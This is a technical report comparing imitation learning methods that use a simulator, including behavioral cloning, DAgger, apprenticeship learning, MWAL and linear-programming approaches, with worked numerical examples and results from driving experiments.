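# Inverse reinforcement learning with a simulator: apprenticeship learning, maximum-entropy IRL and generative adversarial imitation compared

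## Learning from demonstrations with and without a simulator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer a person's goal from examples of their behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward, which is a number scoring each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. IRL instead starts with the behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. A program can then learn the task by pursuing that reward, which normally requires a simulator, meaning anything that returns what happens next when the program tries an action.

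People use demonstrations because many tasks are easier to show than to score. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver weighs following distance against speed, keeps off the curb, may slightly prefer the middle lane and avoids changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng knew how to drive but did not believe they could write down the weights. Engineers in that position usually adjust a reward by hand until the behavior looks right. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the everyday example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

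Imitation learning means learning from demonstrations. Its simplest method, behavioral cloning, copies the expert's actions and needs no simulator. The three methods compared in this report do use one. Apprenticeship learning matches the expert's average values on a chosen set of features. Maximum-entropy IRL finds the most random behavior that has those same averages. Generative adversarial imitation trains a classifier to tell the learner from the expert and rewards the learner when the classifier mistakes its behavior for the expert's. All three take more engineering work than cloning, so it helps to know first where cloning fails.

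### States, policies and rewards

The standard description of such tasks is the Markov decision process. An exercise in Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, supplies a small one. A shop can store up to five widgets. Each day the owner orders zero, two or four more, a random number of customers arrive, and whatever remains is the next day's stock. The stock is the state, the order is the action, and the day's profit is the reward. The dynamics model gives the probability of each next state:

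$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The "Markov" part is the assumption that tomorrow's stock depends only on today's stock and today's order, and on nothing earlier.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(a_t = a \mid s_t = s)$$

A rollout is one run of a policy from a start state to the end, and the horizon, $H$, is the number of steps in it.

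Early IRL work usually builds the reward from features, which are measurable facts about a state such as "the car is in the right lane" or "the car has just hit something". Each feature has a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum:

$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

Some authors prefer to speak of a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed.

Feature expectations are the average total of each feature that a policy collects over a rollout:

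$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less; with $\gamma = 1$ and a fixed horizon, the formula is a plain average of totals. To estimate the expert's feature expectations, Abbeel and Ng add up the features along each demonstration and average the results. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected total reward is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If a driving policy averages 60 steps in the right lane and 0.1 collisions per rollout, and the weights are 1 and −50, its expected total reward is 60 − 5 = 55. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected reward, whatever the weights are.

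The occupancy measure is more detailed. It records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

Multiplying each entry of the occupancy measure by the cost of that state-action pair and summing gives the policy's expected cost, whether or not the cost function is linear in some features. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) relies on an older result that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, whose action probabilities can be recovered by dividing each entry by the total for its state. Different policies can have the same feature expectations, so a learner can match the expert's lane time and collision count exactly and still brake poorly if braking is not among the features.

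### Behavioral cloning and compounding error

Behavioral cloning treats imitation as supervised learning. The demonstrations become a table of states with the expert's action beside each, and the learner adjusts its policy to give those actions the highest possible probability:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Behavioral cloning takes little computation, and *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) points out that it requires no knowledge of the environment's dynamics. It dates back to at least 1988, when the self-driving system ALVINN learned to steer by mimicking human drivers.

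The training data contains only states the expert reached, but the learned policy has to act in the states its own actions lead to. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake 1% of the time on the expert's states. The chance that it completes 100 steps without a mistake is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so nearly two in three runs contain at least one.

What a slip costs depends on what comes next. If the learner is back in familiar territory one step later, each slip costs one step, and the average loss over 100 steps is 1. If a slip leaves the learner somewhere no demonstration covers, and it stays lost until the end, the average loss is about 37 steps. Shorter runs show the pattern of growth better. At the same slip rate, a learner that never recovers loses 0.53 steps on average over a horizon of 10 and 1.97 over a horizon of 20, nearly four times as much for twice the length. That is growth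 with $H^2$, where recoverable slips would give growth with $H$. (By 100 steps the curve is flattening, because nobody can lose more than the whole run.)

This is called compounding error, and Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived the quadratic growth in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) add in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that a clone does this badly on some tasks. Low error on held-out demonstrations is therefore poor evidence of how well a policy will perform when it is run.

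It is less clear how close ordinary tasks come to the worst case. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) cloned experts on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, varying the length of the run (the horizon). With total reward normalized for length, the loss did not grow with the horizon. Their theory assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports strong dependence on the horizon when the state is only partly observable, and suggests that a mismatch between the expert's policy and what the learner can represent matters more than a shortage of data.

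Imitation looks harder with continuous actions, such as motor torques. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that changing the learning procedure cannot always prevent exponential growth in error, and *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a case where the error can grow as $2^H$. Committing to several actions at a time, called action chunking, reduces this growth. Compounding error therefore varies enormously with the task, and a slip rate alone is not enough to predict it.

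### Asking the expert, or running the environment

One remedy is to get the expert's advice in the states where the learner actually ends up. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced, does this in a loop:

1. The learner clones an initial set of demonstrations.
2. It runs its own policy and records the states it visits.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken.
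4. The labels join the dataset, the learner retrains on everything so far, and the loop returns to step 2.

The loss then grows roughly in proportion to $H$, provided that the expert could recover from a mistake with little added loss. Ross and colleagues tested the method on steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. Unlike a planner, a person tires of labelling states, and Zare and colleagues note that frequent queries produce late or inaccurate answers.

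DAgger uses two resources that cloning lacks: access to the environment, which lets the learner see where its policy leads, and access to an expert who can give the correct action in the states it reaches. A simulator alone produces new states without those correct actions. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, conclude that access to the dynamics is essential for alleviating compounding error. But the improved bound they quote is DAgger's, and as they acknowledge, it also assumes that the learner can query an expert.

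In the setting that Ho and Ermon describe, the learner has a fixed set of expert trajectories, can't request more, and receives no external reward, but it can run its policy in the environment. IRL infers a reward from the demonstrations and uses it to score every state the learner reaches, including states the expert never saw. Drifting off course lowers the total reward over the rest of the run, so, unlike in cloning, the learner has a reason to steer back and can practice doing so. Ho and Ermon say that compounding error is not an issue for IRL, while Zare and colleagues say only that IRL is less sensitive to it. The milder claim seems safer, since a reward inferred from demonstrations may be wrong in states the demonstrations don't cover.

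### Why demonstrations do not settle the reward

In IRL, we are given a Markov decision process without its reward function, along with a policy or a set of demonstrations, and the goal is to find a reward under which the observed behavior is optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the central difficulty, which they called degeneracy, as the fact that a great many rewards meet this condition. The simplest is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behavior optimal because no other behavior could earn more.

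The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out their condition for a finite number of states. Label the expert's action in every state $a_1$. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for each alternative action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0$$

Here $P_a$ is the table of next-state probabilities under action $a$, and $R$ lists the reward of each state. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ gives the total discounted reward from each state onward under the expert's policy. The condition holds if the expert's action leads, on average, to next states at least as good as those any other action would lead to. If $R = 0$, every entry is zero, so the condition holds for any policy.

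Ruling out the zero reward does not help much. Martin's lecture notes, *Lecture6 IRL*, list other sources of ambiguity. A reward that is the same in every state is also consistent with any behavior. Multiplying a reward by five leaves the best behavior unchanged, as does shaping, which roughly means adding a bonus on entering a state and subtracting it on leaving. Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among the remaining rewards. They preferred rewards that put the widest gap between the expert's action and the next best, and small rewards that are zero in most states. Both rules fit into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, but they reflect the analyst's preferences rather than anything learned about the expert.

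The ambiguity can be harmless if the learner only has to match the expert in the environment where the demonstrations took place. A policy with the expert's feature expectations earns the same true reward as the expert, even if the method never finds the true weights, as long as that reward is a weighted sum of those features. The ambiguity can do harm when the learned reward is used in a new environment. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the set of all rewards that explain the same behavior the "feasible set", and warn that its members can lead to different policies once conditions change. For example, a driver who always takes one particular avenue might prefer high speed limits or might prefer the avenue itself. If the avenue closed, the rewards for these two preferences would lead to different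 routes.

### What a simulator can provide

"Access to a simulator" covers several quite different things. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, using the widget shop.

| Access to the environment | What the learner can do | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| None | Study the demonstrations | Read the expert's old ledgers |
| Rollouts from the start state | Run its policy from the beginning, again and again | Open with the usual stock and trade day after day |
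| Resets to chosen states | Begin a rollout partway through, for example where the expert once was | Open with three widgets, because the expert's ledger has such a day |
| Queries of any state-action pair | Draw a next state for any state and action, visited or not | Draw one possible tomorrow for a stock of five and an order of four |
| Fully known dynamics model | Look up the probability of every next state and compute averages exactly | With a stock of two and an order of two, tomorrow's stock is 4, 3, 2, 1 or 0 with probabilities 10%, 30%, 30%, 20% and 10% |

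A learner that can reset to every state and then take any action has query access. In practice, the learner can often reset only to states that appear in the demonstrations, which makes reset access weaker than query access.

The kind of access to the environment determines which algorithms can run. Value iteration, a classic planning method, repeatedly updates the value of each state by averaging over all possible next states, so it needs the full dynamics model. Monte Carlo methods average the total rewards from sampled rollouts and need no model. An algorithm that needs only rollouts can also run with any stronger form of access, but a planner that requires a model cannot run on a robot whose dynamics are unknown. Ross and colleagues assume that the dynamics are unknown and complex, and that the only way to learn which states a policy visits is to execute it.

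A simulator can also be a model learned from data. Such a model returns a next state for any query, even one unlike its training data, and Gammelli and colleagues caution that a learner can exploit the model's errors to collect high reward. Being able to query an inaccurate model freely may then be less useful than plain rollouts in the real environment.

### Two budgets

Learning from demonstrations with a simulator uses two resources, expert effort and environment interaction, and a method can need little of one but a lot of the other. Expert effort is measured by the number of demonstrations. Environment interaction is measured by the number of environment steps, where one step is one action that the learner takes in the simulator. Behavioral cloning takes no environment steps. DAgger uses both resources during training, since it runs the policy and then sends the results to the expert.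 IRL methods normally need nothing more from the expert once the demonstrations are collected, and rely on the simulator instead.

IRL can require a lot of computation because each time a method changes its reward, the best policy may change too. To find the new policy, the method has to solve a reinforcement learning or planning problem in an inner loop. For example, 30 changes of reward at 100,000 steps each would take 3 million environment steps, while the demonstrations might contain only a thousand. Ho and Ermon describe many IRL algorithms as extremely computationally demanding for this reason. With a fully known model, a planner may take no environment steps, but it has to sweep through the states, so computing time grows with the number of states.

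Whether demonstrations or environment steps are the tighter limit depends on where the steps are run. A simulator can run millions of steps overnight. On a car or an aircraft, each step takes real time, and Zare and colleagues warn that the repeated interaction can be unsafe. A method that needs very few demonstrations is therefore not necessarily the most practical, and the number of demonstrations it needs is hard to interpret without the number of steps.

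### Three routes to work

We can compare the methods by hand using a small example. A commuter has three routes to work. Each route has two features, the share of the trip on highways and the share on city streets.

| Route | Features (highway, streets) | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | (1, 0) | 6 |
| Streets | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Mixed | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 |

The features average (0.7, 0.3) over the ten demonstrations. A policy here is three probabilities that add up to one, and its feature expectations are the average features of the routes it picks.

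No single route has features (0.7, 0.3), but many policies reach that average. One copies the commuter's own frequencies of 60%, 20% and 20%. Another takes the highway 70% of the time and the streets 30%, and a third takes the highway 40% of the time and the mixed route 60%. All of these policies earn the same reward on average if the reward is a weighted sum of the two features.

The reward is equally undetermined. If the commuter always chose optimally, all three routes would have to be equally good, and with these features that happens only when the two weights are equal. Such a reward rates highway and streets the same, although the commuter took the highway on six trips in ten. To go further, a method must either drop the assumption that every demonstration is optimal or match the average without trying to recover the reward.

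The example can show how each method chooses among policies that fit the demonstrations. Because it has a single decision ($H = 1$), it cannot show compounding error, which requires a mistake at one step to affect later ones.

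## Apprenticeship learning in a highway driving simulator

The commuter's ten trips were not enough to identify the reward behind them, but apprenticeship learning does not require knowing the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng look for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's, and they use rewards only to find one.

Apprenticeship learning assumes that the expert is trying to maximize a reward $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, though the expert may not succeed. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The reward at each step is therefore at most 1, and the discounted total for any policy is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The learner has the features, the dynamics and the demonstrations, but not $w^*$.

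### Why matching the features is enough

Suppose the learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's. The difference in value between the two policies is then

$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu(\pi_E)| \;\le\; \|w^*\|_2 \, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz (the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths), and the second holds because the length of $w^*$ is at most 1. As with an exact match, the result holds whatever the weights are, which is why Gammelli and colleagues present apprenticeship learning as a way around reward ambiguity.

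Unlike behavioral cloning, feature matching also needs no record of the expert's actions, because the states alone determine the features. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of learning to drive from a video that shows how the car moves but not how the driver uses the controls.

### The max-margin algorithm

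It remains to find such a policy, and checking them all is hopeless. With four actions and 16,384 states, as in the gridworld below, there are $4^{16384}$ deterministic policies. Abbeel and Ng build up a short list instead:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin $t$.
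3. If $t \le \epsilon$, stop.
4. Use those weights as a reward and compute the optimal policy for it.
5. Compute that policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

In symbols, step 2 on iteration $i$ computes

$$t^{(i)} = \max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1} \; \min_{j < i} \; w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu^{(j)})$$

This inverse reinforcement learning step guesses a reward that would make the expert score higher than everything found so far. It uses the same calculation as a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. Here one group is the expert's single point, and the other is the learner's list of points. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the procedure as a contest between a linear classifier and a learner trying to fool it. Generative adversarial imitation later replaced the linear classifier with a neural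 network.

When the algorithm stops, its list contains at least one policy for every possible weight vector that performs within $\epsilon$ of the expert under those weights. The true weights are unknown, so the algorithm returns the whole list rather than a single policy. A person can then choose one, and by Carathéodory's theorem they need to examine at most $k+1$ policies, where $k$ is the number of features.

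The other option is to mix the policies. The learner finds the weighted average of their feature expectations that is closest to the expert's, then uses the weights as probabilities. It draws one policy at the start of each rollout and follows it to the end. The mixture's average features are close to the expert's, but a single rollout may look nothing like the expert's driving. For example, if the expert splits every trip evenly between the left and right lanes, a mixture that stays left on half its trips and right on the other half spends the same average time in each lane.

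### Projecting onto the three routes

The projection algorithm is simpler and needs no special solver. It keeps track of one point, $\bar\mu$, the feature expectations of the current mixture. The reward weights are the arrow from that point to the expert's, $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$. After planning for this reward, the algorithm draws a line from $\bar\mu$ to the new policy's feature expectations and moves to the point on the line nearest the expert. The new policy's share of the mixture is

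$$\lambda = \frac{(\mu_{\text{new}} - \bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_E - \bar\mu)}{\|\mu_{\text{new}} - \bar\mu\|^2}$$

For the commuter, $\mu_E = (0.7, 0.3)$. The algorithm starts with a policy that always takes the streets, with features (0, 1), so the weights are (0.7, 0.3) − (0, 1) = (0.7, −0.7). Under this reward the highway scores 0.7, the mixed route 0 and the streets −0.7, so the best response is the highway, with features (1, 0). The formula gives $\lambda = 1.4/2 = 0.7$, and the new point is (0.7, 0.3). This equals $\mu_E$, so the algorithm stops after one round of planning. The resulting policy takes the highway on 70% of days and the streets on 30%. It never takes the mixed route, although the commuter chose it on two trips in ten.

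Starting from the mixed route gives a different result. The first weights are then (0.2, −0.2), the highway is again the best response, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The result is 40% highway and 60% mixed, which matches the features equally well. The method has no rule for choosing among matching policies, so the result depends on the arbitrary starting policy. Maximum-entropy IRL chooses the most random matching policy.

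The weights only show which features the current mixture has too little or too much of, and they are zero once the match is exact. They don't explain the commuter's behavior, because anyone maximizing (0.7, −0.7) would take the highway every day.

### What the theorems ask for

Abbeel and Ng prove two theorems about the cost of all this. Theorem 1 says that, if the expert's feature expectations are known exactly, both algorithms stop after at most

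$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

iterations. The proof is geometric. The new policy is optimal for the current weights, so it scores at least as well as the expert in that direction, and a line drawn to it must pass closer to the expert than the current point does. How much closer depends on how far off to the side the new policy lies. In the worst case, each iteration multiplies the distance by

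$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{k + (1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}}$$

and the starting distance is at most $\sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$.

Theorem 2 deals with estimation. To come within $\epsilon$ of the expert's value with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. Take 64 features, an error of 10% of the maximum value, so that $\epsilon(1-\gamma) = 0.1$, and 95% confidence. Then

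$$m \ge \frac{128}{0.01}\,\ln\frac{128}{0.05} \approx 100{,}450 \qquad\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(8/0.1)}{\tfrac12\ln(1 + 0.01/64)} \approx 56{,}100$$

The iteration count is high because the proof guarantees a reduction of only 0.008% per iteration. The proof also assumes that the expert's features are known exactly. When the learner has to estimate them, the proof of Theorem 2 splits the permitted error equally between the estimate and the algorithm. The algorithm's tighter tolerance raises the count to about 260,000.

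Neither bound depends on the number of states. Recovering the reward can be much harder. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) shows that finding a reward that generates the expert's policy can take on the order of $n \log n$ samples, where $n$ is now the number of states. Part of the difference arises because their learner has to estimate the dynamics from observed trajectories, while Abbeel and Ng's learner is given the dynamics through the simulator.

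### The gridworld

The experiments needed far less than the theorems allow. The first used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, in which the learner could move in four compass directions. Each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the learner in a random direction. Abbeel and Ng divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave each region one feature, which is 1 when the learner is inside it. About one region in ten carried a positive reward, and the expert followed the optimal policy for these rewards.

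When the expert's feature expectations were known exactly, the two algorithms approached the expert at similar speeds over 30 iterations, though the projection version was slightly faster. Abbeel and Ng then estimated those expectations from varying numbers of demonstrations and compared the results with three simple imitators. One copied the expert's action in any cell the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. Another always took the expert's most common action in each region, and the third drew actions at random according to how often the expert had taken them in that region.

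Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copier needed. The two regional imitators never reached that level because one rule per region is too crude. The comparison slightly favors apprenticeship learning, since its score comes from whichever returned policy did best under the true reward. A user without that reward would have to choose a policy by inspection or use the mixture.

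Some of the gap between theorem and experiment comes from the features. Theorem 1 allows all 64 features to be at their maximum at once, but a learner on the grid is only ever in one region at a time. The largest possible distance between two policies, scaled by $1-\gamma$, is therefore $\sqrt{2}$ rather than 8. Using $\sqrt{2}$ in the same argument reduces the bound from 56,100 iterations to about 1,060. That is still well above 30, as expected for a guarantee that must hold in the worst environment with those features.

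### Five driving styles

In the driving simulator, the car travels at a fixed 25 meters per second (56 mph) on a three-lane highway, faster than all the other traffic. It has five actions, one for each lane and one for the grass on each side. Because the car can't brake, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Five features indicate the car's lateral position, and ten indicate the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

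One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad. At ten steps per second, each demonstration had 1,200 steps. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations per style, and a person then chose a policy by inspection. The table gives the percentage of time steps in each condition, with the demonstrator's figure first and the learner's second.

| Style | Collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road, right | Weight on collisions |
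|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid crashes, prefer the right | 0.0 / 0.01 | 20.3 / 22.9 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7 / 13.3 | 46.7 / 32.0 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.234 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | 29.1 / 25.5 | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty: return to the road to hit cars | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 70.6 / 73.3 | 0.108 |
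| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 6.0 / 5.4 | 100 / 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.009 |

Most of the figures agree to within a few percentage points. The big exception is the nasty driver, whose learner spent 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with 47% for the demonstrator. The weights behind that policy are almost equal for the middle lane (0.049) and the right lane (0.058), so the learner had little reason to prefer either when no car was within reach.

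The weights on collisions also make sense. They are negative for the two careful styles, positive for the two aggressive ones and close to zero for the driver who ignored traffic. Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory gives no guarantees about the weights. They also couldn't score the policies against a true reward, since there wasn't one, so they based the claim that the learner reproduced every style on the feature averages and on watching the videos.

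For 15 features and the same 10% error, the bound in Theorem 2 is about 19,000 demonstrations, but one was enough here. The theorem counts each demonstration as one sample, however long it is, while two minutes of highway driving contains many separate encounters with traffic.

### A planner at every iteration

Learning from so few demonstrations relied on extensive access to the simulator. Step 4 requires finding the optimal policy under a new reward on every iteration. In the gridworld, Abbeel and Ng computed it exactly with value iteration, which needs the full dynamics model, and in the driving task they solved a discretized version of the problem. They did not use the demonstrations to learn the dynamics. Thirty iterations meant solving 30 planning problems for each driving style. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) calls this repeated planning the main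 practical limitation of the early algorithms.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, tested apprenticeship learning with a simulator that only returns samples. In their version of the highway, each iteration used 1,000 rollouts of 40 steps to estimate a policy's features, plus 1,000 steps of Q-learning, a method that improves a policy from sampled experience. Over 50 iterations that comes to about 2 million environment steps, nearly all of them used to estimate features. Their theory for this setting requires the number of rollouts per iteration to grow with the square of the iteration number.

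They also showed that the projection algorithm is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, which dates from 1956 and minimizes a curved function by solving a series of linear problems, each of which is a planning problem here. This connection reveals a weakness in the algorithm, because a poor policy that enters the mixture early loses its share only slowly. Zahavy and colleagues added "away steps" that cut the share of such policies directly. With these steps, the number of iterations grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$, although the rate also depends on a geometric constant that differs between environments. Away steps converged faster in both their driving test and a small gridworld.

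Shani and colleagues removed the inner loop that solves for the best policy. Their algorithm instead makes one small improvement to the policy and one small change to the cost function on each iteration. A neural-network version performed about as well as generative adversarial imitation on simulated control tasks.

### A game against the reward

A policy that matches the expert's features is almost as good as the expert and also almost as bad. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, set out to remove the second half of that. They treat the task as a game in which the learner picks a policy $\psi$, possibly a mixture, and an imagined opponent picks the weights that make it look worst beside the expert:

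$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\,\min_{w}\,\big[\,w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E\,\big]$$

The opponent's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the designer is in effect assuming that more of any feature is never worse. If some policy has more of every feature than the expert, it is better under any weights the opponent could pick, so $v^*$ is positive. $v^*$ is never negative, because copying the expert is always an option.

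Their algorithm is called MWAL, for multiplicative weights apprenticeship learning. It starts with equal weights on all features and then repeats three steps. It plans for the current weights, compares the resulting policy's features with the expert's, and multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the comparison. A feature on which the policy falls short gains weight relative to the others, so the next policy pays more attention to it. After $T$ rounds the output is an equal mixture of all the policies, with the guarantee

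$$V(\psi) \ge V(\pi_E) + v^* - \epsilon$$

The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, while Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with $k \ln k$. For the earlier target of 64 features, 10% error and 95% confidence, and with exact planning, the formulas give about 16,800 rounds and 14,100 demonstrations. The number of rounds is best compared with the figure of 260,000, which also allows for estimation error. The saving in demonstrations isn't specific to the game, because it is enough to estimate each feature accurately on its own when the weights add up to 1. Syed and Schapire believe the same analysis would apply to the projection algorithm.

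The comparison of the projection algorithm and MWAL used a simulated highway with three features: avoiding collisions, staying on the road and speed. A fast expert who was indifferent to crashes had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection algorithm reproduced that rate exactly, while MWAL drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly, had 2.23 collisions per second and left the road 8 times per second. The projection algorithm copied the expert on all three features, while MWAL drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

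MWAL also produced that last result with no demonstrations, so the good driving came from the signs the designer had given the features, not from the bad expert. The same signs would prevent MWAL from learning Abbeel and Ng's nasty style, since no allowed reward favors a crash. A designer who is unsure of a sign can include both a feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, and the method reduces to imitating the expert.

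Syed and Schapire also sketch how to learn without a dynamics model. The learner estimates the dynamics from the demonstrations wherever the expert went often, and treats everywhere else as a dead end. The number of demonstrations required grows with the cube of the number of states. For the 128 by 128 grid, that cube is about 4.4 trillion, which gives some idea of how many demonstrations the simulator made unnecessary.

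### One linear program

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the repeated planning with a single optimization. Its unknowns are the entries $x_{sa}$ of the occupancy measure, and they must satisfy a conservation rule:

$$\sum_a x_{sa} = \alpha_s + \gamma\sum_{s',a} x_{s'a}\,P(s \mid s', a), \qquad x_{sa} \ge 0$$

The visits to a state equal the probability $\alpha_s$ of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Every set of numbers $x_{sa}$ that satisfies this rule is the occupancy measure of some policy. The program finds the occupancy measure that maximizes the smallest advantage over the expert on any feature. Both the rule and the advantages are linear in $x$, so standard software can solve the problem in a single run. Dividing each $x_{sa}$ by the total for its state gives the policy.

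The result is one ordinary policy rather than a mixture. To turn a mixture from the older algorithms into a single policy, one can average its members' occupancy measures, weighted by their shares in the mixture, and then apply the same division. Averaging their action probabilities directly would be wrong, because some members visit a given state more often than others.

On a 128 by 128 grid with 64 regions, the linear program took 80 seconds on a desktop computer to reach 95% of the expert's value, and the fastest form of MWAL took 308 seconds. On a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 regions, the linear program took 11 seconds and MWAL took 1,128. But MWAL learned better policies when the expert was poor. Syed and colleagues used three driving experts, each excellent on one feature and mediocre on the others, and scored the learned policies under 10,000 random sets of weights. The fast expert averaged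 8.25, while the policies learned from it averaged 9.83 with MWAL and 8.84 with the linear program. The ranking was the same for the other two experts. The linear program has no good way to choose among policies when several beat the expert.

It also asks the most of the simulator. The conservation rule contains every transition probability, so the program can't run on rollouts alone.

### Features that leave something out

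All these guarantees assume that the designer has chosen the right features. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is $w^*\cdot\phi(s)$ plus an error that never exceeds $\epsilon_R$ in any state, the extra loss is at most proportional to $\epsilon_R$. For their own method, Syed and Schapire give the explicit term $2\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$. The factor of two arises because the error can lower the learner's reward and raise the expert's at every step. Since the maximum value is $1/(1-\gamma)$, an error of up to 0.05 per step can add a loss of up to 10% of that maximum.

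This is reassuring if the features are slightly inaccurate, but not if one is missing. Suppose two states have identical features but their true rewards differ by $g$. Any weighted sum of the features gives both states the same score, so it must be wrong by at least $g/2$ in one of them, and the bound allows a loss of $g/(1-\gamma)$. That loss occurs if the expert spends every step in the better state and the learner spends every step in the worse one, even though their features match perfectly.

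When Abbeel and Ng explain why driving is hard to score, they mention not changing lanes too often, but the 15 features in their driving experiment record position and distance, not lane changes. A learner could match the nice driver's 60% in the right lane while constantly weaving in and out of it, and the feature expectations would not show the weaving.

Adding features lets a weighted sum express more rewards, but Theorem 2 then requires more demonstrations. With one feature for every state-action pair, the sum can express any reward, and the feature expectations become the occupancy measure. Even one feature for each of the 16,384 cells in the gridworld would raise the requirement from 100,000 demonstrations to about 44 million. Syed and Schapire's formula gives only about 24,000, but it still requires the weights to add up to 1, so each cell gets very little reward when thousands share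 it.

The demonstrations can also carry no information about a feature that is on the list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models a demonstrator who attends to some features more than others. If the demonstrator ignores a feature, every weight on it explains the demonstrations equally well. A feature-matching algorithm will still reproduce that feature's average, as if the demonstrator had intended it.

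Later work has tried to automate the choice of features. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) built features by combining simpler ones with logical "and", keeping the combinations relevant to the expert's behavior. Their *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011) allowed the reward to be a nonlinear function of the features. In *ELEMENTAL* (2024), a model that handles both images and text writes the features as code. After each round of training, it compares the learner's feature averages with the demonstrator's and may rescale, rewrite or discard a feature that does not match. Discarding a feature is risky because it improves the match whether or not the behavior improves.

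In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) use a neural network to learn the features during training. As in the projection algorithm, the reward weights are the difference between the expert's feature expectations and the learner's, but the learner takes a small step toward a better policy instead of solving for the best one, as Abbeel and Ng do. The method was tested on ten simulated control tasks, with a single demonstration of each that did not include the expert's actions. Its average return was 16% higher than that of competing methods, including behavioral cloning and several adversarial methods. Jain and colleagues assume, without proving it, that features learned this way are rich enough to express the expert's reward.

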